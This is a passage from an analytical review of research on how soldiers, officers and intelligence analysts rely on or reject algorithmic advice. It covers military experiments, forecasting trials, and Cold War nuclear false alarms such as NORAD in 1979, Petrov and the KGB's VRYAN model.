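The aversion figure is a poor measure of what anyone thought of the algorithm. If a cadet correctly calls an aircraft friendly, the algorithm agrees, and the cadet keeps the answer, the coding appears to count that as rejecting right advice, because the cadet didn't switch. A group that identified every aircraft correctly and had no opinion about algorithms would score about 50 per cent for "algorithm aversion", because half of the advice was right and they would never need to change an answer. The actual scores, 44 and 45 per cent, are close to that ceiling.

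A proper measure would use only the rounds in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. The paper doesn't give that number, but the practice scores allow a rough estimate. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right and the civilians 52 per cent. If they did equally well in the easy rounds, cadets rejected about 30 of about 59 useful corrections, or half, and the civilians rejected about 304 of about 382, or 80 per cent. On those assumptions, the cadets were considerably better at accepting good advice, whereas Kahn and colleagues found no difference. The estimate is fragile, especially for the cadets. If their accuracy was 72 per cent instead of 77, their rejection rate rises to about 60 per cent. The researchers could settle the question with the data they already have.

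For now, the experiment is evidence that cadets resist wrong advice better than comparable civilians, but it provides almost no evidence that soldiers are averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from participants' confidence in their first answers.

### Why the cadets might have done better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education deserves some of the credit, but say they can't prove it. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but the experiment didn't compare cadets who had been taught about it with cadets who hadn't.

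Knowledge of AI is a weak candidate explanation. The cadets averaged 0.41 on the index and the matched civilians 0.25, and Kahn and colleagues argue that this puts the cadets further along the curve, towards good calibration. The raw averages in the earlier article support this, but in its fitted model people change their answers most at a score of almost exactly 0.41. Kahn and colleagues weighted the index differently, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. In their own regression, a person's score did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, but the regression tested only for a straight-line relationship and would have missed a curve.

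Skill seems a more obvious explanation, because the cadets were much better at recognising the aircraft. A gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but those scores are based on five pictures, which is too crude a test of ability to account for all of the difference in skill.

The two groups also differed in nationality, which the regression doesn't adjust for. The cadets were training to be American officers, while the civilians came from nine countries. The surveys were also three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because the aircraft pictures hadn't changed and most people still know little about AI. But chatbots became common in those years, and Horowitz and Kahn's own theory is that a little exposure to AI changes how much people rely on it.

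Finally, the experiment measured only errors of commission. In the rounds without advice, participants couldn't revise their answers, and they never had to notice anything on their own. The cadets might have been as likely as Skitka's students to miss an event that an aid didn't flag.

### Israeli personnel and a copy of a targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, 2026) has by far the largest military sample of these studies, with 2,015 Israeli personnel across two experiments. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for targeting. Participants judged intelligence about possible targets, from either the system or human intelligence officers, and decided whether to approve a strike. The project's description, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*,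 left open whether decision-makers would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer people because of AI's limitations and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for its mistakes.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from a human officer than from an AI system, especially when they expected heavy collateral damage. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. He notes that legal scholars often assume officers will approve a machine's recommendations without scrutiny, and that few have tested this. He also cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

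In the second experiment, participants saw more of the information behind each recommendation, and the gap between the human and the system disappeared. According to a reader's comment on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), a post that reproduces the paper's abstract, they saw three pieces of source data for each strike. The abstract concludes that such explanations reduce aversion and promote "more thoughtful evaluations" of the system's recommendations.

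Explanations may improve judgement, but a smaller gap could arise in several ways. Participants might have checked the source data, found it convincing and approved for good reasons. They might also have found any detailed recommendation more persuasive, including a bad one. In the experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, students who were told why an aid might make mistakes relied on it more, even when it was poor. The extra detail might also have made participants more critical of the human officers. To show that explanations improve judgement, researchers would have to include some recommendations that the source data contradicted and test whether participants rejected more of them when given explanations.

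Another reader of Schneier's post wondered whether personnel behave differently when researchers are watching, given press reports that operators in Gaza approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds. The worry is reasonable, because a soldier in a study of AI and targeting can probably guess that careless approval would look bad, and has no queue of other targets waiting.

### Labels on a video

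Participants in an Australian experiment could see the person they might shoot, whereas the Israeli participants had to judge a target using information from a person or a system.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy played the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon protecting a reconnaissance team. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which an unknown person approached the team or walked past it. They moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked if they decided to shoot. Under their orders, they could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent, and they knew from the briefing that civilians in the area also carried weapons.

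The researchers filmed two series of clips with actors. In one, the person wore civilian or military clothes and carried a rifle or a camera. In the other, the person was a man or a woman with a gun or a phone. Clips had correct labels, incorrect labels or none. The labels and the boxes shown with them were like those of Athena AI, a commercial program that recognises objects in video. For every scenario, the researchers had decided beforehand whether the law of war and the participants' orders required the participants to shoot or hold fire.

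The labels, whether correct or incorrect, made no detectable difference to the quality of the trainees' decisions. The project's full report, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), limits this conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes.

Within that limit, ignoring the labels was probably good judgement. The label "rifle" adds almost nothing for someone who can see the rifle. The crew of the Vincennes could not see the airliner and had only their equipment's reports, so the Australian result has little bearing on a case like theirs. The labels also named objects without recommending shooting. In the experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, failures could do more damage when an aid recommended an action, so a box marked "hostile" might have had more effect.

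The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. The 81 trainees each watched 12 clips, making 972 decisions in total, and about a third of these involved incorrect labels if the researchers divided the clips evenly. If trainees made the wrong decision in 10 per cent of clips without labels and 15 per cent of clips with incorrect labels, a comparison of this size would miss the difference about half the time. For a weapon, 50 per cent more wrong decisions would be serious.

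Dobos and colleagues point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume soldiers will take notice of it. One reason the pessimists give is "moral buffering", the idea that people may defer to a machine to spare themselves guilt if things go wrong. The experiment tested this idea only weakly, because a trainee who shot an actor in a video had little guilt to avoid.

### What senior officers say they would trust

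In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Most were between 36 and 55, and future generals and admirals will come from this group. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate descriptions whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature affects the ratings.

Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large war. The descriptions varied in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how far humans controlled it, how many civilians died, how much it helped the mission and who regulated it. After each description, the officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

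Precision had one of the clearest effects on trust, which averaged 0.59 for moderately precise technology, 0.62 for substantially precise technology and 0.70 for the most precise. Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence (0.68) than for strikes. Their trust was higher when humans kept some control and when the technology was regulated internationally.

These preferences are sensible, and Lushenko argues that they contradict earlier claims that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. They show that senior officers distinguish better tools from worse ones when someone lists the differences for them. But the officers received no advice and made no decision. Ranes and colleagues found that aviators' trust ratings didn't predict how they used the automation, so an officer who rates an imprecise system low in a survey may still follow it when busy.

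The descriptions also included outcomes, such as how many civilians had died, which an officer deciding whether to act on a recommendation would not yet know.

Lushenko presents the study as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but the officers read about technology used on the ground, in the air or in space for tasks such as strikes and protection. Brookings' *Trust but verify*, a plain-language account of what appears to be the same experiment, describes the subject as partnering with AI on the battlefield. Lushenko thinks officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war. He may be right, but advice about an opponent's intentions has no "precision" in the sense that a strike does.

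### Why fewer approvals may be good judgement

The four military studies are easy to group together as evidence that soldiers distrust AI. They asked people to do quite different things, and only two of them had a right answer:

| Study | Participants | What they did | Was there a right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 American cadets | Identified an aircraft, received advice and could change their answer | Yes |
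| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | Approved or rejected strikes on information from a person or a system | No |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Watched a person on video, with or without labels, and decided whether to shoot | Yes |
| Lushenko | Officers at two American war colleges | Rated their trust in technologies from descriptions | No |

When an experiment's task has no right answer, researchers can show that people treat two sources differently, but not which source they treated correctly. This limitation matters most for the Israeli experiments, because they most closely resemble the decisions that worry critics of military AI.

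The central finding, that people are more reluctant to approve strikes based on the system's assessment when many civilians are at risk, could reflect a bias against machines. But a careful officer who thought the system slightly less reliable than a human colleague would act the same way. Suppose the officer thinks a human source is right about a target 90 per cent of the time and the system 80 per cent. Hitting a genuine target is worth 100 units, and the strike will harm bystanders equally whether or not the target is genuine. Leaving aside the further harm of killing the wrong person, the strike is worthwhile if 100 times the chance that the target is genuine exceeds the harm to bystanders. If that harm is 30 units, the officer should approve the strike based on either source. If it is 85, the officer should approve based on the human's assessment, which makes the strike worth 90, and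 refuse based on the system's, which makes it worth 80. The officer's opinion of the two sources is the same in both cases, but approvals differ only when the expected harm is high.

Whether that opinion is justified depends on how accurate the real system is compared with real officers. If the system is more accurate, refusing its targets is under-reliance. If it is less accurate, approving fewer of its targets is good calibration, and using explanations to close the gap would be a mistake.

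The reader who described the paper's source data also reports that participants approved more strikes if they felt vengeful towards the enemy, were men or were politically conservative. These characteristics presumably affect how much participants value destroying a target and sparing the people nearby, but they don't make the target more likely to be genuine. Approval rates therefore reflect participants' values as well as their trust in the source.

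Officers can prefer human sources and still rely too much on the system. If they approved 90 of every 100 targets from human analysts and 75 of every 100 from the system, when only 50 in each group were genuine, they would be favoring the analysts, but at least 25 of the 75 system targets they approved would be false. Comparing only the two approval rates would miss this over-reliance.

Researchers could test this with a replica of a targeting system. They could load it with old cases in which investigators later established who or what the target was, include a realistic share of mistakes, and give officers a long queue of targets to review. They could count how many of the system's wrong targets the officers approved and how many of its right ones they refused, and do the same for targets from human analysts.

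## Interviews and forecasting trials with intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts write judgements, for example that a government will probably survive the year, and state how confident they are. Other people act on these judgements, and analysts rarely have to approve a strike or identify an aircraft themselves. One report may contain several judgements. *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* points out that the 2007 American estimate on Iran covered when Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme, whether it had restarted the programme and how much fissile material it had imported.

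Intelligence analysts work from partial evidence, some of which an opponent may have planted. An analyst who believes a forged document may never discover the mistake, whereas a missile crew that misidentifies an aircraft usually does. The same document can also fool software that reads it. *Research Needs for Trusted Analytics in National Security Settings* (Stracuzzi and Speed, 2020), a presentation from Sandia, adds that an opponent might manipulate a tool so that it reports too much confidence.

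Analysts often don't know how accurate they are, which makes it hard to judge whether a tool is better. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, wrote that people kept asking for his "batting average" and that no question was harder to answer. *How Good Is Your Batting Average?* (2016), published in the CIA's journal, describes how he and his deputy tried to answer it by checking the judgements in more than 200 estimates from 1955 to 1962. Agencies can also ask whether a report followed the rules of good analysis or affected a decision. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, finds none of these tests perfect.

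Some analysts think nobody should score forecasts. MITRE, which does research for the American government, quotes one who calls forecasting "a fool's errand" and another who argues that an early warning is more useful than an accurate one that comes too late. The second objection is a good one, but it concerns how much harm each kind of mistake does, and an agency could take that into account and still score forecasts.

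### What a judgement has to show

The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, the standard for American intelligence analysis, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. They must explain how uncertain their main judgements are and why, and distinguish evidence from assumptions. They must also consider alternatives, argue logically, make accurate judgements and explain any change from earlier ones.

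To use a model's output in a report, an analyst therefore needs to know what sources the model drew on, how it reached its answer and when it tends to fail. A language model's assessment without sources doesn't meet the standard, however good it is. The analyst can still use it as a lead and rebuild the argument from the original reports, but doing so uses up some of the time the tool saved.

The directive also defines the words analysts use for probabilities. "Unlikely" means a chance of 20 to 45 per cent, so a model's forecasts of 22 and 44 per cent would both reach the reader as "unlikely". If missing an attack is twice as bad as a false alarm, a minister should act when the chance is above one in three, but "unlikely" covers chances on both sides of that threshold. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested how such rounding affected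 the accuracy of 888,328 geopolitical forecasts. Replacing the numbers with broader categories consistently made the forecasts less accurate, even with the categories recommended to analysts.

Less is known about how analysts interpret uncertainty when a language model reports it. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a study plan from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, proposes showing analysts several outputs from AI models with information about how uncertain each one is, then interviewing them about what they think that information means. The laboratory has not published results. The interviews should reveal misunderstandings, but finding out whether a confidence display improves decisions would require testing it.

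### Why an analyst might overrule a model

Stracuzzi and Speed say that even people who trust an analytical tool may use it badly. Developers, they say, tend to assume that people don't use these tools because they don't trust them, and so try to build trust by making the tools more accurate or explaining them better. Stracuzzi and Speed reject both the expectation that these changes will lead people to trust the tools and the expectation that trust will help.

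They use a doctor with a Covid test as an example. Suppose researchers know exactly how likely the disease is, given the test result and the patient's symptoms, and the doctor's diagnosis differs from what that probability implies. The researchers can't tell from the diagnosis alone whether the doctor gave the test too little weight, had seen patients in whom the symptoms meant something different, misjudged a symptom, or weighed everything correctly and then made a mistake in reasoning.

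The problem is worse with analysts, because the researchers seldom know the correct probability either. An analyst who rejects a forecast that a coup is unlikely might be overconfident, or might have a source in the army whose reports the model never received. Rejecting good advice is fairly clear evidence of under-reliance in an experiment where everyone has the same information, but often not in an intelligence agency.

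Other Sandia researchers studied simulations of societies, which became popular in the 2000s for studying insurgency and terrorism. *Challenges in Computational Social Modeling and Simulation for National Security Decision-Making* (McNamara, Trucano and Gieseler, 2011) reports on a workshop of sixteen people, most of whom had helped to build such models. The participants could not agree on what "prediction" meant for a society, so a customer would have trouble holding a modeller to a forecast. They also doubted that people without training in modelling or social science could use the simulations responsibly.

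The workshop did find building a model useful, because it forces people to state their assumptions and discover where they disagree. This may be worth more than the finished model. An analyst can learn a lot from a simulation without believing its output. *Productive Skepticism*, the title of a 2011 Sandia conference paper on the same subject, is a good name for this attitude.

### The CIA's political models

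From the 1980s the CIA used a model called Policon, and later a similar one called Factions, to forecast political decisions. Policon came from the work of the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita. For each group with a stake in a decision, analysts estimated what it wanted, how much influence it had and how much it cared. The program then predicted the outcome of the bargaining.

A much simpler model shows how this works. Suppose a country is deciding how many foreign military bases to keep, on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (all). The legislature wants 20, the president 60 and the army 90. Each one's weight is its influence multiplied by how much it cares, which gives 48, 50 and 72, or 170 in total. The forecast is the position where the sum of the weights, added in order from position 0, passes half the total, or 85. Adding the president's weight to the legislature's brings the sum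 to 98, so the forecast is the president's position, 60. If the analyst decides that the legislature cares less and cuts its weight to 18, the total falls to 140. The legislature and president then have 68, just under the new halfway mark of 70, so the forecast jumps to the army's position, 90.

So the model depends heavily on the analysts who supply its numbers, though it adds a consistent way of combining them. VRYAN, a Soviet model for judging the risk of an American nuclear attack, similarly depended on the officers who supplied its reports.

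Stanley Feder, a CIA political analyst, published an assessment of the forecasting model Policon in 1995. *Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) reports the main results. Policon and the analysts who supplied its data both predicted the right direction about 90 per cent of the time. Policon hit the "bull's eye" about 60 per cent of the time, twice as often as the analysts. When the model and the analysts disagreed, the model was right.

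These claims fit together only if the disagreements were mostly about the exact outcome, because a model that was right in every disagreement about direction would have scored higher than the analysts. Some of the difference in bull's eyes may come from how analysts write. *The New Nostradamus*, a blog post, quotes Feder as saying that the CIA's analyses, even when right, were vague compared with the model's forecasts. An analyst who writes that a government "will resist pressure for reform" can't hit a bull's eye. Policon had to produce a number, which may explain much of its advantage.

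The psychologist Philip Tetlock objected that a 90 per cent success rate means little unless we know how hard the questions were, since some outcomes, such as a dry day in Phoenix, are easy to forecast. Bueno de Mesquita replied with a list of difficult questions the CIA had put to his models, including who would replace Ayatollah Khomeini and whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. But the years of the forecasts are still classified, so outsiders can't check how much analysts already knew at the time.

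He also compared a newer model with the assumption that nothing would change. He used each to forecast, from 1980 data, how democratic about 100 countries would be in every year to 2008. Assuming no change gave smaller errors in the 1980s, but the model did better after 1990. However, he built the model long after most of those years, when he already knew that the Cold War had ended and many countries had become democracies. Using only old data in the model doesn't entirely remove that advantage.

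Feder thought the CIA's culture limited the use of such models. An "analyst" there was someone who wrote reports, while people who used models were "methodologists". If he was right, showing analysts that the models had a better success rate wouldn't have been enough to change their habits.

### Accurate forecasts that few reports cited

In 2010, the US intelligence community opened a prediction market on its classified network, where staff traded points on whether events would happen. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts before funding ran out in 2020. In *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022), one insider estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the forecasts.

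Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the market or a related forecasting programme. They sorted the answers by the obstacles mentioned:

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, including a lack of career incentives | 60% |
| Little interest in numerical probabilities | 56% |
| Not knowing or believing that the forecasts were accurate | 48% |
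| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

Only two people mentioned transparency, even though developers put so much effort into explaining their tools. The interviewers had asked how to turn new forecasting projects into permanent programmes, which tends to prompt answers about bureaucracy. The forecasts also came from colleagues, and an analyst might want a much fuller explanation of a forecast from a neural network.

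Ignoring the prediction market was under-reliance only if its forecasts would have improved the reports. Samotin and colleagues say the market was more accurate than traditional analysis, and Stastny and Lehner (2018) had compared the two directly. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, thought this conclusion premature. The comparison is difficult because reports seldom give numbers, so somebody has to decide what probability "likely" stood for. A vague report might score badly because the reader guessed the wrong probability.

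### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, later tested whether people forecast better with help from statistical models. Its *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* ran for nearly three years, until May 2020. The participants were members of the public, but the questions resembled some that analysts face, such as questions about future exchange rates, epidemics and deaths in conflicts.

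In one trial, unpaid volunteers saw a chart of past data for each question. Some of them also saw a forecast from a standard statistical model, which projected the data forward and showed a margin of error. Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, estimated how much weight they gave it with a simple equation:

final forecast = α × own view + (1 − α) × model's forecast

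Participants hadn't recorded their own views before seeing the model's forecast, so the researchers inferred those views from the forecasts of volunteers who saw only the chart. The average α, the weight participants gave their own view, was 0.86. At that weight, someone whose own forecast was 40 per cent would move to about 46 per cent after seeing a model forecast of 80 per cent. The variance of people's forecasts fell from 0.073 to 0.052 when they could see the model's, which is close to the drop expected from an α of 0.86.

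Abeliuk and colleagues judge this apparently severe under-reliance less harshly than the model's overall accuracy might suggest. The model was about as accurate as the people, and averaging the forecasts of two equally accurate forecasters is usually best if they make separate mistakes. But the model was sometimes much worse than the people, and in their simulations, giving it more weight on every question lost at least as much where it was poor as it gained where it was good. Knowing when to use it produced larger gains.

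Some participants did know when the model was helpful. The researchers split participants into halves by their accuracy on other questions. The more accurate half gave the model more weight overall, and noticeably more on questions where it was helpful. In the less accurate half, the increase on those questions was about a third as large and might have been due to chance. Both halves gave the model more weight when it supported what they already thought. An α near 1 could mean either distrust of the model or great confidence in one's own view, and the method can't separate the two.

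People sometimes made the opposite mistake of relying too much on the model, which the average does not show. On a question about the South Korean won, people without the model moved towards the right answer as the date approached, while those who could see the model's forecast stayed closer to that forecast.

IARPA reports that the competition's forecasts beat the best forecasts from people alone by 10 per cent. That matches a 2019 trial with 398 questions, in which the best combined system had an error score of 0.307, compared with 0.340 for the best human-only system. Most of the gain came from collecting more human forecasts and combining them better, although some of those forecasters had seen a model's predictions. In a separate comparison, groups that could see the predictions were about 6 per cent more accurate than groups that couldn't, and adding the models' own forecasts to the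 average improved it by another 2 or 3 per cent, but neither gain was statistically significant by itself.

Access to the models helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. Participants who could adjust a model's settings rarely did. Models were more useful when there were few human forecasts to combine, which may be usual in an agency with only a handful of experts on a small country.

### When models forecast as well as professionals

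The models in IARPA's competition mostly extended trends and were little use on questions with no data series, whereas language models can read the news. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026) reported that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. No AI had previously won the forecasting contest, which is open to people and machines. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, whereas the gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

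These are strong results, because the bots had to commit themselves before anyone knew the answers. They also make it more expensive to ignore a model. Suppose an analyst and a model make independent mistakes, and set the analyst's average error at 1 (measured as the squared distance from the best forecast anyone could have made). The error of the combined forecast then depends on how much weight the analyst gives the model:

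| The model's own error | Model gets 14% of the weight | Model gets half | Model gets two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as good as the analyst) | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 (better than the analyst) | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 10 (an opponent has deceived it) | 0.94 | 2.75 | 4.56 |

An analyst who gives the model 14 per cent of the weight, like the volunteers in IARPA's trial, gains almost nothing when the model improves. The analyst's error is 0.26 higher than it needs to be with a model as good as the analyst, and 0.42 higher with the better one. But the weights that work best with a good model produce very large errors when the model is deceived. The table's figures also depend on the analyst seeing through the deception. If the deception fools both the analyst and the model, no choice of weights will help much.

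Public contests provide little evidence of how often a model would be deceived in intelligence work. Their questions need clear answers that arrive fairly soon, and adversaries have little reason to plant documents to mislead the entrants. Whether Iran had secretly halted its weapons programme would have been a poor contest question, because nobody could have settled it from public sources. The contests also don't test whether a model can tell a good secret source from a bad one, or notice that three reports all came from the same dishonest source. Analysts may not be good at this either, and an agency that never scores them can't know whether the model would be worse.

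## Accident investigations and declassified records

A few officers have had to decide within minutes whether a nuclear attack had begun, and several crews have had to decide whether to shoot at a real aircraft. Nobody in a laboratory or a forecasting contest has faced such a decision. The records of these events show what trained people did with a tool's output when lives depended on it. In the best-documented cases, investigators also recovered the machine's recordings and could compare what it displayed with what the crew remembered.

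### A missile attack on every screen

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a huge Soviet attack. It also appeared at Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's bombers and land-based missiles, and in the Pentagon's command centre. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that a local fault seemed unlikely because the attack appeared in all three places, and that the missiles appeared to be heading for the targets an all-out attack would need to destroy.

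According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing its computers with software designed to simulate a realistic Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live display. Newspapers blamed a technician who had loaded the wrong tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists still gives that explanation. But NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

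Officers took precautions before they knew whether the warning was true. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war took off without the president aboard. Officers also checked the display against data from the satellites and radars that were supposed to be feeding it, and none had detected a launch. The alarm lasted about six minutes.

The officers correctly rejected the warning when deciding whether to retaliate, the decision that mattered most. They followed it on smaller decisions, such as launching ten fighters, and were probably right to. Launching fighters does little harm if the alarm is false, so even a small chance of an attack justifies it, whereas retaliation would require near certainty. But the precautions carried some risk. After more false alerts the following year, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers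 might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, and an official would not rule it out.

Displays at three command centres showed an attack under way, but they all used the same data, so together they were no stronger evidence than one display. The satellites and radars provided the independent check.

A NORAD computer's routine messages normally reported that "000" missiles had been launched, but in June 1980 it replaced some of the zeros with twos, and bomber crews started their engines. The National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, an official talking paper from the time, records that displays in different command centres disagreed about the number of missiles and that no sensor had detected any, which made this alarm easier to reject.

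Engineers suspected that a 46-cent chip had caused the false alerts, but Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that they could not get it to fail again. Brown expected more false alerts and put his confidence in "human safeguards", meaning the people who read the data. The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks this was too optimistic, because officers might have reacted differently during a Soviet missile test or a crisis between the two countries. A missile test is an especially troubling case, because the sensors would have detected the missiles and checking them would not have given officers a clear answer.

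NORAD also built a separate test facility, which cost $16 million according to Gizmodo, to keep simulations out of the live system. A radar test in March 1980, four months after the big false alarm, showed why this was needed. Officers in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) describe how the system mistook a simulated target for a real one during the test. The error did no harm because the radar was not yet in service.

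The best-known story about the November 1979 alarm may describe a later one. In his memoirs, Robert Gates, who had worked at the White House, writes that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back and was a minute from calling the president when the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. But Sagan puts the November alarm just before nine in the morning in Colorado, whereas the alert of 3 June 1980 came in the early hours. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski and may have combined the two alarms.

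### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the Soviet centre that received data from early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile launches.

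Petrov later explained that he doubted the warning because a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles and because he did not fully trust the new system. The first reason is a good one because five launches would be a very strange way to start a nuclear war, whereas a faulty sensor could report any number. The same reasoning would not have exposed the false alarm at NORAD in 1979, when the simulated attack was as large as a real one.

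The second reason shows that trust in a tool may depend heavily on its recent history. An officer who had watched the satellites work perfectly for ten years might have trusted them. Interviews Petrov gave years later are the main source for his thinking, and in some he said he had never been completely sure.

### VRYAN, a score for the danger of war

VRYAN, the Soviet model for judging the risk of an American nuclear attack, was supposed to show months ahead whether the balance of power had become dangerous, not to warn of missiles in flight. The main account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990). The board, a group of outside advisers to the American president, read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews.

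By the board's account, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. The database had 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret economic figures. The program combined these data into a single score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, though they preferred 70. They considered 40 the critical threshold. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

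A score like this depends heavily on the weights. In an invented example, Soviet military strength is 90 per cent of America's, the economy 35 per cent and technology 25 per cent. Weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent would give a score of 60.5, which counted as safe. Weights of 20, 40 and 40 per cent would give 42, close to the critical threshold. The factors that decided a war of tanks and factories in the 1940s were a poor guide to the right weights for a nuclear war.

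The KGB also had to assume that the United States would be inclined to attack if it became strong enough. The board thought an accurate model would have shown the Soviet Union to be highly vulnerable, so the score may have been roughly right even though the warning people drew from it was wrong. Checking the model's arithmetic could not have tested the assumption about American intentions. The closest test was the 1950s, when the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons and did not attack.

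### Reports to satisfy headquarters

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main task was to detect preparations for a nuclear strike. KGB stations abroad began collecting signs of these preparations in an operation that shared the model's name. From February 1983, stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new.

According to the board, none of the political officers working on the task at the London station believed that an attack was close, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They kept sending reports anyway. In March 1984, the station sent Moscow a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". Another officer sent an urgent message after listening to the BBC. Moscow had asked for news of blood drives, so the station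 reported a local campaign for donors, and headquarters praised the report as especially interesting.

In a passage quoted by the Nuclear Museum, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later explained that his colleagues were sceptical but that none of them wanted to lose credit by contradicting headquarters.

The reports usually reached Moscow without sources or context, and some of them went into the database. A reader there would have seen them as independent evidence for the same conclusion, although the stations had sent them in answer to the same request. A hundred such reports might have been hardly better evidence than one. Regular reports that nothing had happened would have been useful evidence against an attack, but the London station often failed to send them, and Moscow had to keep reminding it.

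Some of the signs were also poorly chosen. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study for the CIA, describes how KGB officers in London had to watch the price that blood banks paid donors, which headquarters expected to rise before a war, but British donors were unpaid. Fischer compares this with 1941, when Soviet military intelligence reportedly watched the price of mutton in occupied Europe because a German army invading Russia would need sheepskin coats. Hitler expected to win before winter and didn't buy the coats, so an analyst who relied on mutton prices would have made an error of omission.

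### Did Soviet leaders believe the model?

The board wrote that Soviet leaders were "highly dependent on a computer model", but its report gives little support for this. The board suspected that the model appealed to them because it seemed scientific and nearly all of them had trained as engineers. But it acknowledged that the model's influence on the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, was "not clear", and that it had no evidence of military plans tied to the model's score. According to a partly censored passage with its source removed, the Soviet Union would have attacked within weeks of the score falling below 40.

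Later evidence weakens the claim further. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Miles draws on archives from across the former Soviet bloc to argue that the project was still at the research stage in November 1983, when a NATO exercise called Able Archer supposedly almost caused a war. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) gives this some support. In it, Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, records what a KGB general told the service's officers in August 1984. The KGB had set up a division for the project only the month before and was still revising its list of warning signs. The general also cautioned that computer projects could fail if their designers did not settle the basics first. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* dates a KGB catalogue of 292 such signs, some concerning the White House car park, to 1984 or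 1985.

This is hard to reconcile with a finished model whose scores had gone to the Politburo every month for years. The KGB may have had two projects, one to calculate relative strength and one to watch for signs of attack, and the board may have treated them as one. The East German papers mostly concern the watch, so they do not disprove that the calculation existed. Fischer reports that the KGB used a computer program for a 1981 estimate that the United States was winning the Cold War, but he cites only a newspaper article.

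The National Security Archive (2018) argues that the fear was genuine and has published Andropov's 1981 speeches as evidence. In them, Andropov, who would soon lead the country, told his officers to watch for a nuclear strike, but the passages the Archive quotes don't mention a computer score. Both sides cite a conversation from that July in which Andropov said that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". Miles takes this to mean that Andropov thought the Americans understood the risks, while the Archive finds it ominous. If Andropov meant what he said, he disagreed with the model's main assumption.

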